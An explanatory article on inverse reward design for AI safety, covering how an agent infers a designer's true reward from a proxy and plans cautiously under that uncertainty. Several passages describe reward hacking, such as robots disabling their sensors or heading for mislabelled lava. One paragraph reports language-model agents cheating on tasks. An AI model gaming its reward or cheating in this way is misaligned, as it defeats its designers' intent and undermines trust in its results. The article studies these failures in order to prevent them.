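# Risk-Averse Planning over a Reward Posterior in Inverse Reward Design

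## Proxy rewards, true rewards and planning

Inverse reward design is a method for artificial intelligence agents whose goals come from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation an agent can reach. An engineer writes that function with certain surroundings in mind. The agent treats it as evidence about what the engineer wants, and as good evidence only for those surroundings. It infers a range of reward functions the engineer might have meant, and in unfamiliar surroundings it looks for a plan that performs reasonably well across that range. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Pieter Abbeel, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, sets out the method and tests it on small simulated maps.

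### States, features and weights

The method models an agent using a *Markov decision process*, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting to collect reward. The process has a set of states, which are the ways the environment can be, and a set of actions the agent can take. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. (Earlier history makes no difference, which is what "Markov" refers to.) A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a horizon fixes how many steps the agent has. A Markov decision process without its reward function is a *world model*, which describes what would happen but not whether it would be good.

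A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over several actions, for each state and time step. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states the agent passes through. Planning means using the world model and the reward function to compute the policy with the highest expected total reward. It takes the reward function as given, so a planner optimizes a badly chosen one as efficiently as a good one.

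Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work with *linear* rewards. A linear reward describes each state by a list of numbers, its *features*, such as 1 for "is grass" and 0 for "is not grass". Each feature has a *weight*, its value per unit. Adding up the features along a trajectory gives the trajectory's *feature counts*, and the total reward is the weighted sum of those counts:

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

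Here ξ is the trajectory, φ(ξ) is its feature counts and w is the list of weights. Suppose a robot on a grid earns 10 for reaching a target, −1 for each dirt cell it crosses and −3 for each grass cell. A trajectory that crosses five dirt cells and one grass cell to reach the target earns 10 − 5 − 3 = 2. When trajectories are random, the same sum uses the policy's expected feature counts.

The feature counts of a plan depend on its path, not on the weights. An agent that knows the counts can therefore revalue the plan under different weights with a few multiplications, which is useful when it is unsure what the weights are. A feature that never occurs on a trajectory has a count of zero, so its weight has no effect on the total, whether that weight is 0 or −1,000.

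### A robot that nobody told about lava

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' running example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot, Rob, to drive to a target location. She expects it to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise both. She uses its outputs to build a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava. The perception system has never had lava as an input, so its classification is meaningless, the reward based on it is arbitrary, and Rob may well drive into the lava.

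The *proxy reward* is the function Alice wrote, and the *true reward* is the one that captures what she wants. The true reward would penalise lava heavily, but Rob never observes this function. In the *training environment*, the lawns and paths Alice had in mind, both functions lead to the same behaviour because every trajectory has a lava count of zero. Testing Rob there would therefore not reveal the proxy's fault. The fault matters only in the *test environment*, the new place where Rob has to act.

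*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways in which a wrong reward function leads to harm. A *side effect* is harm the agent does because the proxy leaves something out. For example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way because its reward doesn't account for the vase. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designer did not intend. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add an older textbook example, a vacuum cleaner that spits out its dust to collect it again.

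The perception system's output for lava is arbitrary, so lava could cause either failure. If the system classes lava as dirt, Rob crosses it on the way to somewhere else, and the damage is a side effect. If it classes lava as the target, Rob deliberately goes to the lava and collects the reward, which is reward hacking. In both cases Rob is applying the proxy outside the conditions Alice wrote it for, so one remedy might address both.

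Adding a lava penalty solves the problem only for lava. Amodei and colleagues point out that a room contains many things that, like a vase, could be disturbed, and that a designer may not be able to list and penalise every possible disruption. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats this difficulty more formally. It proves that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent optimising a fixed proxy over outcomes brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. The proof relies on a strong assumption that the value of one outcome (or one group of similar outcomes) gives no information about the value of another.

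Flawed proxies still cause trouble in practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) covers iterative reward design (also abbreviated "IRD"), in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a robot policy on it and revises the function by trial and error. One such policy, for scratching a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Language-model agents also cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists cheating rates for models released in November 2026 that range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

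### The reward design problem and its inverse

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, formalize the choice of a reward function as an optimization problem. They start from a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole lifetime, and a distribution of environments the agent might face. The optimal reward function is the one that produces the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it.

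The optimal reward need not resemble the fitness function. In one experiment, a learning agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being only hungry (−0.01), and every function that beat the best fitness-only reward also penalised thirst. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) argue more generally in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent is limited in what it can achieve, its designer can gain by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

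Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take over this framework and narrow it to one environment that the designer knows. Their version of the *reward design problem* has four ingredients:

- the true reward function
- a world model of the training environment
- a set of proxy reward functions the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory once the agent has a particular proxy in that environment

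The designer picks a proxy from the set, aiming for the resulting behaviour to score highly on the *true* reward in the training environment, and does not consider other environments.

For Singh and colleagues, the proxy departs from the goal because the agent is a limited learner and a well-chosen departure helps it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also differ in attributing the departure to the designer, who makes mistakes and cannot foresee everything. This changes how an agent should treat its own reward function. Following the proxy to the letter would be sensible if an expert had tuned it for every environment the agent might meet, but Alice tuned hers only for lawns and paths.

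In *inverse* reward design, the agent works backwards from the designer's proxy to infer which of a set of candidate true rewards the designer probably had in mind. It also knows the training environment and the other proxies the designer could have written. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, also infers a hidden reward function, but from demonstrations of good behaviour rather than from a written reward function.

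The answer takes the form of probabilities. A *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the candidates before it takes the proxy into account. A *posterior* is the set it arrives at afterwards, having shifted weight towards the candidates that make the proxy unsurprising. Suppose Rob starts out at even odds on whether Alice minds grass. Suppose also that a designer who minds grass would write a grass-penalising proxy nine times in ten, and one who does not mind it would still do so three times in ten. Alice's proxy does penalise grass. The posterior probability that she minds it is then

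(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Now take the same question about lava, again at even odds. The training environment contains none, so a designer who dreads lava and one who is indifferent to it are equally likely to write any given proxy. The two likelihoods cancel and the posterior stays at 0.5. Rob has learned something about grass and nothing about lava. (The figures of nine and three in ten are invented. Inverse reward design gets such numbers from an observation model, a formula for how likely a designer is to write each proxy.)

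Amodei and colleagues had already suggested giving an agent a probability distribution over reward functions, with a prior on which random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added an account of what the agent should be uncertain about. An agent equally unsure about everything would have little reason to go to the target, but one that is fairly sure about grass, dirt and targets and unsure about lava can go to the target while being careful about lava.

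### Two routes to a target

The agent's degree of caution is a separate matter, which a small example can illustrate. An agent can reach a target by two routes. Reaching the target gives a reward of 10, and each step on dirt gives −1. The long route has ten dirt steps, so its total reward is 10 − 10 = 0. The short route has four dirt steps and one cell of a terrain that was absent from the training environment. If *u* is the weight of that terrain in the true reward, the short route's total reward is 10 − 4 + *u* = 6 + *u*.

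The agent's reward posterior gives u three possible values. With probability 0.6, u is −1 and the new terrain is as undesirable as dirt. With probability 0.2, u is +4 and the designer would be glad to have the agent cross the terrain. With probability 0.2, u is −20 and the terrain is something like lava.

| Weight of the unseen terrain (u) | Probability | Value of the short route | Value of the long route |
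|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.6 | 5 | 0 |
| −20 | 0.2 | −14 | 0 |

A proxy that omits the terrain in effect gives it a weight of 0, which makes the short route worth 6. None of the three candidates gives the route that value.

The example simplifies the reward posterior by making the agent certain of every weight except u. In a real posterior, all the weights are uncertain, including those for familiar terrain.

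The probabilities in the table describe the agent's uncertainty about what the designer wants, not chance in the outcome of a trip. The agent knows exactly where each route goes and what it will cross. The designer's wishes stay the same from one trip to the next, so if u is −20, every crossing loses 20 points, and taking the short route a hundred times would not average the loss away. According to the agent's probabilities, the short route scores 5 or 10 points more than the long one with a combined probability of 0.8, and 14 points less with probability 0.2.

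## Inferring the true reward from the proxy

In the two-route example, the agent's probabilities were given. In inverse reward design, the agent computes them from the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores highly under the true reward. The proxy's weights need not resemble the true ones. Under this assumption, if two proxies send the robot along the same path in training, the designer is equally likely to write either.

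This assumption makes the proxy depend on a particular environment. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the proxy is instead statistically independent of the environment given the true reward, so an agent using that model would have no reason to trust the proxy more in one environment than in another.

### The observation model

As a formula, the assumption reads

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃)

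- w̃ stands for the proxy's weights and w\* for the true weights.
- M̃ is the training environment.
- φ̃ is the expected feature counts of the behaviour that the proxy induces in M̃, so w\* · φ̃ is the expected *true* reward of that behaviour.
- β is the *rationality parameter*, which sets how good the agent assumes the designer to be at choosing a proxy that works in training.
- The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, the agent divides each value by the sum of the values for all the proxies the designer could have written.

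The agent finds φ̃ by planning in the training environment with the proxy as its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer imagines the robot as a good but imperfect planner, which follows each trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃ · φ(ξ)).

When β is zero, every proxy is equally likely, so the agent learns nothing from the designer's choice. As β grows, the designer becomes more certain to pick the best proxy available. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a reason for the exponential form. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some average amount, the exponential rule has the maximum entropy, so it assumes the least beyond that fact. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. The right value of β depends on the units of reward, since doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling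 β. According to Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, β may also need tuning to the application, because too low a value wastes information and too high a value can lead to overfitting.

Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference, from proxies given a true reward to true rewards given a proxy:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate for the true weights and P(w) is its prior probability. Z(w) is the *normalising constant*, the sum (or integral) of exp(β w · φ) over the behaviour of every proxy the designer could have written. It is the same for every proxy but varies with w, so the agent can't leave it out.

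Z(w) measures what the designer passed over, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relate this to *pragmatics*, the study of how people interpret language in context. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Models of this reasoning start with a literal listener, who takes words at their dictionary meaning. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener works back from the words to what the speaker probably meant. The designer corresponds to the speaker, and a robot that optimises the proxy as written corresponds to the literal listener. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay put would have said that instead.

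### A worked example with grass

In training, a robot can reach its target by crossing two grass cells or by taking a detour over four dirt cells worth −1 each. The designer has two proxies, one for each route, and picks the one that produces the detour. The agent assigns equal prior probability to grass being worth −5 or −1, and sets β to 0.5.

| Weight of grass | True value of the detour | True value of crossing the grass | Likelihood of the detour proxy | Posterior |
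|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4 | −10 | 0.953 | 0.78 |
| −1 | −4 | −2 | 0.269 | 0.22 |

If grass is worth −5, the likelihood of the detour proxy is exp(0.5 × −4) divided by exp(0.5 × −4) + exp(0.5 × −10), or 0.135 / 0.142 = 0.953. If grass is worth −1, crossing it is the better route, and the likelihood is 0.135 / 0.503 = 0.269. The prior odds are even, so the posterior probability that grass is worth −5 is 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.269) = 0.78.

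The detour contains no grass, so the numerator is 0.135 in both cases and all the information comes from the normalising constant. The agent still learns about grass from the detour because the designer could have chosen the grass route but didn't.

A more trusting agent, one with a higher β, draws a stronger conclusion from the same choice. The posterior on −5 rises to 0.98 when β is 2, but reaches only 0.59 when β is 0.1. Jeon and colleagues show that as β goes to infinity, the likelihood becomes a hard constraint that the chosen behaviour must be worth at least as much as every alternative. Here, −4 must be at least twice the weight of grass, so grass is worth −2 or less and the agent rules out −1.

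### Terrain that was absent from training

Now suppose the robot may later meet lava, whose weight is u. Neither training route crosses any, so the likelihoods cancel as they did for Rob. If grass is worth −5, the likelihood of the detour proxy is 0.953 whether u is +4, 0 or −20, and the posterior on u equals the prior. (A prior can link terrains, for example by supposing that designers who dislike grass tend to dislike lava too. Evidence about grass then shifts the probabilities for lava, but only by way of a link that the prior already contained.)

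The agent cannot infer the weight of a feature that the training environment lacks, which Mindermann and colleagues list as a limitation of their own version of the method. The probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the unseen terrain in the two-route example must therefore have come from the prior, and the agent's caution about new terrain is only as good as that prior. In their experiments, Mindermann and colleagues draw every weight uniformly from between −9 and 9. An agent with this prior would consider unfamiliar terrain as likely to be good as bad, and would give a weight of −20 no probability. If the prior instead kept every weight close to zero, the agent would cross lava with little hesitation.

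The weights of some features present in training also stay uncertain, like those of absent features. Both training routes end at the target, so the target's value cancels too, and the designer's choice between the routes gives the agent no information about how much the target is worth. The agent can learn this only by supposing that the designer could have written proxies that led somewhere else. And if two features always occur together in training, the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights, so the agent can't tell which of the two the designer cares about, which matters for reward hacking.

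### Approximating the constant

The normalising constant has one term for each possible proxy, and computing each term requires solving a planning problem. Two proxies give only two terms, but realistic weights allow infinitely many proxies, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations.

The first replaces the full set with a sample. The agent draws N sets of weights, plans with each of them in the training environment and records the resulting feature counts φ₀ to φ_N−1. For a candidate w it then computes

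Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w · φᵢ)

The first term uses φ_w, the feature counts of a robot that optimises the candidate w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report only that including this term helped in practice. A likely reason is that a small sample may contain no proxy that does well under w. The constant would then be too small, and w would look more plausible than it is. The first term ensures that the sum always includes the best behaviour for w.

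The second approximation sums over trajectories rather than proxies:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This constant comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which a demonstrator follows each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(w · φ(ξ)). For β demonstrations with average feature counts φ̃, the product of their probabilities is exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w). The agent in effect runs the proxy in the training environment, treats the result as β expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them. The more the designer is trusted, the larger β is.

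In the grass example, where the two routes are the only trajectories, the pretend-demonstration formula gives likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.345 and a posterior of 0.74, against 0.78 for the exact calculation. (At β = 1 the two calculations agree, since here each proxy corresponds to one trajectory.)

Like the exact posterior, both approximations stay the same if one adds the same amount φ₀ to the feature counts of every trajectory. Suppose the robot's starting cell is grass, so that both routes gain one grass cell. If grass is worth −5, the detour is now worth −9 and the crossing −15, but the gap is still 6 and the likelihood is still 0.953. In general, the shift multiplies the numerator and every term of the sampled constant by exp(β w · φ₀). In the maximum-entropy constant, each trajectory's term gains a factor of exp(w · φ₀), which becomes exp(β w · φ₀) once the integral is raised to the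 power β. The factors cancel in both cases. Without this property, the agent would favour candidates that make *every* trajectory look valuable, even though this does not help explain why the designer chose one proxy over another.

At the end, the agent usually keeps a collection of *posterior samples*, each a candidate set of weights drawn with the probability the posterior assigns to it.

### Where the assumptions can fail

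**Linear rewards and the prior.** *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that linear rewards, a common simplification in this field, keep reward inference tractable and explainable. They work if the features suit them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue colour values. Since brown contains red, a linear reward that penalises red lava would also penalise brown dirt. Probably no linear reward comes close to what the designer wants. The prior then gives zero probability to anything like the true reward, and updating by Bayes' rule leaves it at zero.

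However, only the agent's candidates for the true reward need to be more complex. The proxies can stay linear because the inference uses only the behaviour they produce. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with a simulated designer whose true reward contained hundreds of interactions between features and who answered a series of questions by choosing among linear proxies. An agent that allowed for such interactions did well, but one that wrongly assumed a linear true reward became confident and still had high *regret* in new environments, meaning that its plans fell far short of the best plan for the true reward. Such misplaced confidence is a problem for a cautious planner, which uses disagreement among the posterior samples to decide where to be careful.

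The observation model treats the designer's errors as random and independent of one another, and the probability of each depends only on how much true value it loses in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real designers may err systematically. A designer who habitually makes penalties too small will do so in every proxy, so more proxies from the same person would make the agent more confident in the wrong reward.

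The agent can also be wrong about which proxies the designer considered. If she never thought of the proxy for the grass route, her choice of the detour gives the agent no information, and the posterior should stay at 0.5 rather than rise to 0.78. The error would be worse if the agent wrongly believed that the alternative was a path over just two dirt cells, because a designer who chose four dirt cells over two would seem to like dirt.

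*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) measured such effects in simulated gridworlds with lava. It used demonstrations as evidence instead of proxies, but the formula has the same structure. The effects were most harmful, with a mean regret of 2.06, when the person lacked the best option and their real options only partly overlapped with those the robot assumed. Mean regret was 0.23 when the person still lacked the best option but the robot's assumed set included all the person's real options. In the extreme, the robot concluded that the person wanted to run into lava.

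Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, but one of their own examples shows the limits of this advice. A person who considers only paths that end at the goal demonstrates a long path through some lava. The robot assumes the person chose from a larger set, which includes a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. It concludes that the person rejected that path, and so infers a badly wrong reward.

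The agent must know which training environment the designer had in mind. If it wrongly believes that she tested the robot near lava, it will infer that she deliberately chose a proxy that lets the robot drive through lava, and conclude that lava is harmless.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulates a mistake of this kind. A speaker helps a listener choose mushrooms, either by naming one to pick or by describing how good a feature such as colour is. The speaker may consider only the current patch or also patches the listener will visit later. When the speaker considered only the current patch but the listener assumed otherwise, the listener read too much into the advice and did worse on future patches than one who took the words literally. A listener who treated the speaker's outlook as unknown, and inferred it together with the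 rewards, drew more conservative conclusions and avoided the problem. An agent unsure of its training environment could likewise put a prior on several possible environments and infer the environment together with the reward.

### Combining several proxies

Designers usually have more than one environment to think about. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each of N training environments without worrying about the others. They call this *independent reward design*. They assume that, given the true reward, each proxy depends only on its own environment, so the agent can multiply the likelihoods:

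P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

Suppose the designer in the grass example also writes a proxy for a second map, where the robot can cross one grass cell or go around over three dirt cells, and this proxy also makes the robot take the detour. The likelihood of the second proxy is 0.731 if grass is worth −5 and 0.269 if it is worth −1. Multiplying in these likelihoods raises the posterior probability that grass is worth −5 from 0.78 to 0.91. The agent still has no evidence about lava, but a proxy written for a map with lava would give it some.

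Ratner and colleagues tested the approach with thirty workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who adjusted reward weights with sliders for five grid maps until the robot followed a path shown on the screen. Sixty others did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Averaged over the two studies, writing a separate proxy for each environment took 51.4% less time than tuning one proxy for all of them, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in environments outside the training set.

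Some of that gain might have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, so Ratner and colleagues also ran the inference on the jointly tuned proxy. This lowered regret on the grid maps, which is direct evidence that treating a proxy as an observation helps, but separate proxies still did better. Their advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. It disappeared when each map had only two, which made the trade-offs trivial, or all five, which made every map as hard as the joint problem. Participants copied a path that the experimenters supplied, so the studies left out the harder job of deciding what the robot ought to do. The robots also planned with the average of the posterior, so the results provide little evidence about cautious planning.

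He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, apply the same rule to a designer who revises one proxy as new environments appear. Each revision has to work in all the environments so far, and the agent multiplies in the revision's likelihood as though the revision were independent of the earlier versions. That independence is doubtful, because a revision usually keeps most of the previous weights. Counting the designer's choice in the grass example twice would raise the posterior on −5 from 0.78 to 0.93 with no new information. He and Dragan also cover the case where the designer adds a feature partway through, which requires the agent to redo the inference for every earlier proxy with the extra weight included.

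The product rule can also combine different kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues show that demonstrations, physical corrections and even someone switching the robot off fit the same formula, each with its own set of options and β.

### When proxies conflict

Multiplication gives poor results if the evidence conflicts because one of the observation models is wrong. For example, on the first grass map with β at 2, an agent that receives one proxy that produces the detour and one that produces a path across the grass ends up more than 99.9% sure that grass is worth −1. Yet a designer who held that view would have written the detour proxy less than 2% of the time. The other candidate explains the pair even worse, so normalising gives almost all the probability to the first, even though both explain the evidence badly.

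Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that the agent should retreat to a broader distribution in such cases. Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design*, builds each posterior sample in two steps. The agent first simulates a set of trajectories, a random share of them from a robot that optimises one input reward and the rest from a robot that optimises the other. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that accounts for the mixture. Repeating this with different shares produces rewards whose behaviour lies between that of the two inputs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any of these rewards does no worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two inputs. The guarantee applies to the environment in which the agent ran the inference.

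In a new environment, the agent also needs the true reward to be among its candidates. The basic method can miss it when one input is right about some features and the other is right about the rest. A variant therefore simulates trajectories from every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other. This covers more possibilities but is less informative about what to do.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues show the trade-off in a small simulated kitchen. Flour can become pasta, or it can become dough and then either cake or toast. One input reward gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The agent avoids irreversible steps that would prevent it from pursuing a reward it still considers possible. It makes dough under the basic method, since both inputs favour something that needs dough, but leaves the flour alone under the variant, because it still considers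 a reward that values pasta and gives nothing for cake or toast.

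## Planning for the worst sampled reward

The simplest way to use a reward posterior is to choose the plan with the highest expected reward. In the two-route example, the short route has an expected reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × (−14) = 2.2, compared with 0 for the long route. The agent therefore takes the short route across the unseen terrain, despite a one-in-five chance that the terrain is something like lava.

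An agent with no uncertainty would do the same if it were sure that u is −3.8, the mean of the three candidates, since 6 − 3.8 is also 2.2. The two agents agree on every plan, because the average of a weighted sum equals the sum at the average weights:

E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent that plans this way ignores the uncertainty it has just computed. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves the equivalence for both linear and nonlinear reward functions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the best plan for the mean reward also minimises expected regret, because the best value achievable under each reward doesn't depend on which plan the agent picks. The equivalence assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts.

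The mean reward can still differ from the proxy, and here it includes a penalty of 3.8 for terrain that the proxy leaves out. But under a prior symmetric around zero, such as Mindermann and colleagues' uniform prior, unseen terrain has a mean weight of zero. An agent planning with the mean reward would then treat lava just as it would under a proxy that omits lava.

### Scoring a plan by its lowest value

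Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use worst-case planning. The agent draws a set of posterior samples w₁, w₂, … and computes each trajectory's reward under every one of them. It keeps only the lowest of these values as the trajectory's score, and follows the trajectory with the highest score:

ξ\* = argmax_ξ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

If the samples include all three candidates for u, the short route scores −14 and the long route scores 0, so the agent takes the long route.

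The short route's lead under the other two candidates doesn't affect this choice. The probability of 0.2 matters only because a less probable candidate is less likely to be sampled.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the aim as penalising trajectories whose value varies widely across the posterior, but the minimum depends only on the lowest value. If the worst candidate for u were −5, the short route would be worth 10, 5 or 1. The agent would take it, even though the long route's value is certain.

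### One minimum per trajectory or one per step

The formula above picks one sample for the whole trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a version that takes a separate minimum at each step and adds up the results:

ξ\* = argmax_ξ Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t. With one uncertain weight, as in the two-route example, both versions give the same scores. They can differ when there are two unseen terrains, A and B. Suppose the agent has two samples. In one, A is worth −10 and B is worth +2, and in the other the values are swapped. A route crosses one cell of each, and its other cells are worth 0.

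| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell of terrain A | −10 | +2 | −10 |
| Cell of terrain B | +2 | −10 | −10 |
| Whole route | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The route across A and B scores −8 if the planner takes one minimum over the whole trajectory, and −10 − 10 = −20 if it takes a minimum at each step. A detour over twelve dirt cells worth −1 each would score −12, so the robot would cross A and B under the first version and take the detour under the second.

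The per-step score is never the higher of the two, because a different sample can be the worst at each step. Whether −20 is too pessimistic depends on what the samples represent. If they are the only two possibilities, the designer must like one of the terrains, and neither reward scores the route as low as −20. If they are two draws from a posterior in which the weights of A and B are independent, the designer may well dislike both terrains, and −20 is a possible score that the samples missed.

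The per-step version is also easier to plan with. The agent replaces each state's reward with the lowest value any sample gives it, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward function. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers the general theory. Uncertainty is *rectangular* when the worst case at one state does not restrict the worst case at another, so planners can adapt the classical step-by-step algorithms. The trajectory-wide minimum lacks this structure because the value of crossing A depends on whether the route also crosses B. For that version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under constraints.

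In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) criticise separate minima for assuming that everything goes wrong at once, which rarely happens in practice. They start from a best estimate for each state and let only a limited number of states deviate from it. In the example, the average weight of each terrain is −4. If one of the two cells may take its worst value, −10, the route scores −10 − 4 = −14, between the other two scores.

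Their argument works best when states go wrong independently. It does not fit unseen terrain well, because all lava cells share one weight, so they are either all bad or all harmless. Limiting the number of terrains that may be bad would suit inverse reward design better than limiting the number of cells.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Worst-case planning has a flaw that planning for the mean does not. Suppose the agent has two options and two posterior samples.

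| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Option 1, minus option 2's features | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Option 2, minus option 2's features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option 1's worst sampled reward is 2 and option 2's is 1, so the agent chooses option 1. Subtracting option 2's features from both options only moves the zero point of the features, which is usually arbitrary, and leaves the gap between the options the same under each sample. But option 1's worst reward is now −1 and option 2's is 0, so the agent chooses option 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that with this zero point, the agent will always choose option 2 unless option 1 is better under *every* sample.

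The subtraction changes both options' expected values by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which has the higher mean. It can affect which has the higher minimum, though, because the amount subtracted differs between samples (here 1 under the first and 3 under the second), and this can change which sample is worst for an option.

The posterior does not determine the zero point of the reward, since shifting every trajectory's features by the same amount leaves the posterior unchanged. Two sampled reward functions can give the same difference in reward between two routes, even if one gives both routes high rewards and the other gives both very low rewards. A planner that takes the minimum of the raw values is sensitive to this difference in overall level, although nothing the agent does can affect it.

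The same problem arises when an agent learns a reward from people's comparisons between pairs of options. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give an example with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second weight but none about the first, because both actions have the same first feature. The uncertainty about the first action's value can therefore be arbitrarily large, while the uncertainty about the difference between the two actions' values is bounded. Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector from all features before taking the worst case, and suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

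Worst-case planning methods can differ in the reference point they measure reward against, and this can change which plan they choose. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an expert takes a top route worth 100 under one candidate reward and 70 under another, while a bottom route is worth 90 under both. By raw value, the bottom route has the better worst case, 90 against 70. Measured against the expert, the bottom route scores −10 or +20 and the top route scores 0 under both rewards, so the top route has the better worst case.

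### Three reference points

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore subtract a reference value cᵢ from the reward under each sample before taking the minimum. They consider three choices.

The agent sets the features of its starting state to zero, so that every sample gives that state the same value. Any other plan then has to do better than staying there under every sample. When the samples disagree strongly about everything else, the agent stays, or tries to stay, where it is.

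Doing nothing is a reasonable default for a robot parked on a path, but less so for one that starts on the unseen terrain of the two-route example. Compared with staying put, stepping onto dirt (worth −1) gains 19 if u is −20 but loses 5 if u is +4. The worst case is therefore −5 for moving and 0 for staying, so with no target in reach the robot would stay in what may be lava.

**The training feature counts.** Here the reference is φ̃, the proxy's expected feature counts in the training environment, and the score becomes

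minᵢ wᵢ · (φ(ξ) − φ̃)

A trajectory with the same feature counts as in training scores exactly 0 under every sample. The agent therefore defaults to reproducing those counts, which for Rob means driving to the target over familiar ground. (The per-step version uses the average features of a training step.)

Scoring plans relative to the training behaviour helps when training left some weights uncertain. Suppose the target's weight is +12 in some samples and −5 in others. A trip to the target over ten dirt cells, at −1 each, is then worth 2 or −15. If plans are scored by raw value, the robot stays put, because the trip could be worth −15 and staying put is always worth 0. If the same trip is also the training behaviour, it scores 0 under both samples, and staying put scores −2 or +15. The robot then makes the trip, because its worst score is 0, compared with −2 for staying put.

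*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds a similar reference point into its set of candidate rewards. Every candidate must give an existing reference policy the same average reward and the same variance, and must correlate with the proxy to a stated degree on the situations that policy visits. The planner then evaluates its new policy with the candidate that is worst for that policy as a whole. The worst case is arbitrarily bad in situations the reference policy never visits, because nothing constrains the candidates there.

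**The other trajectories available.** The third reference value is the logarithm of a normalising constant, computed for the environment in which the agent is planning:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) dξ

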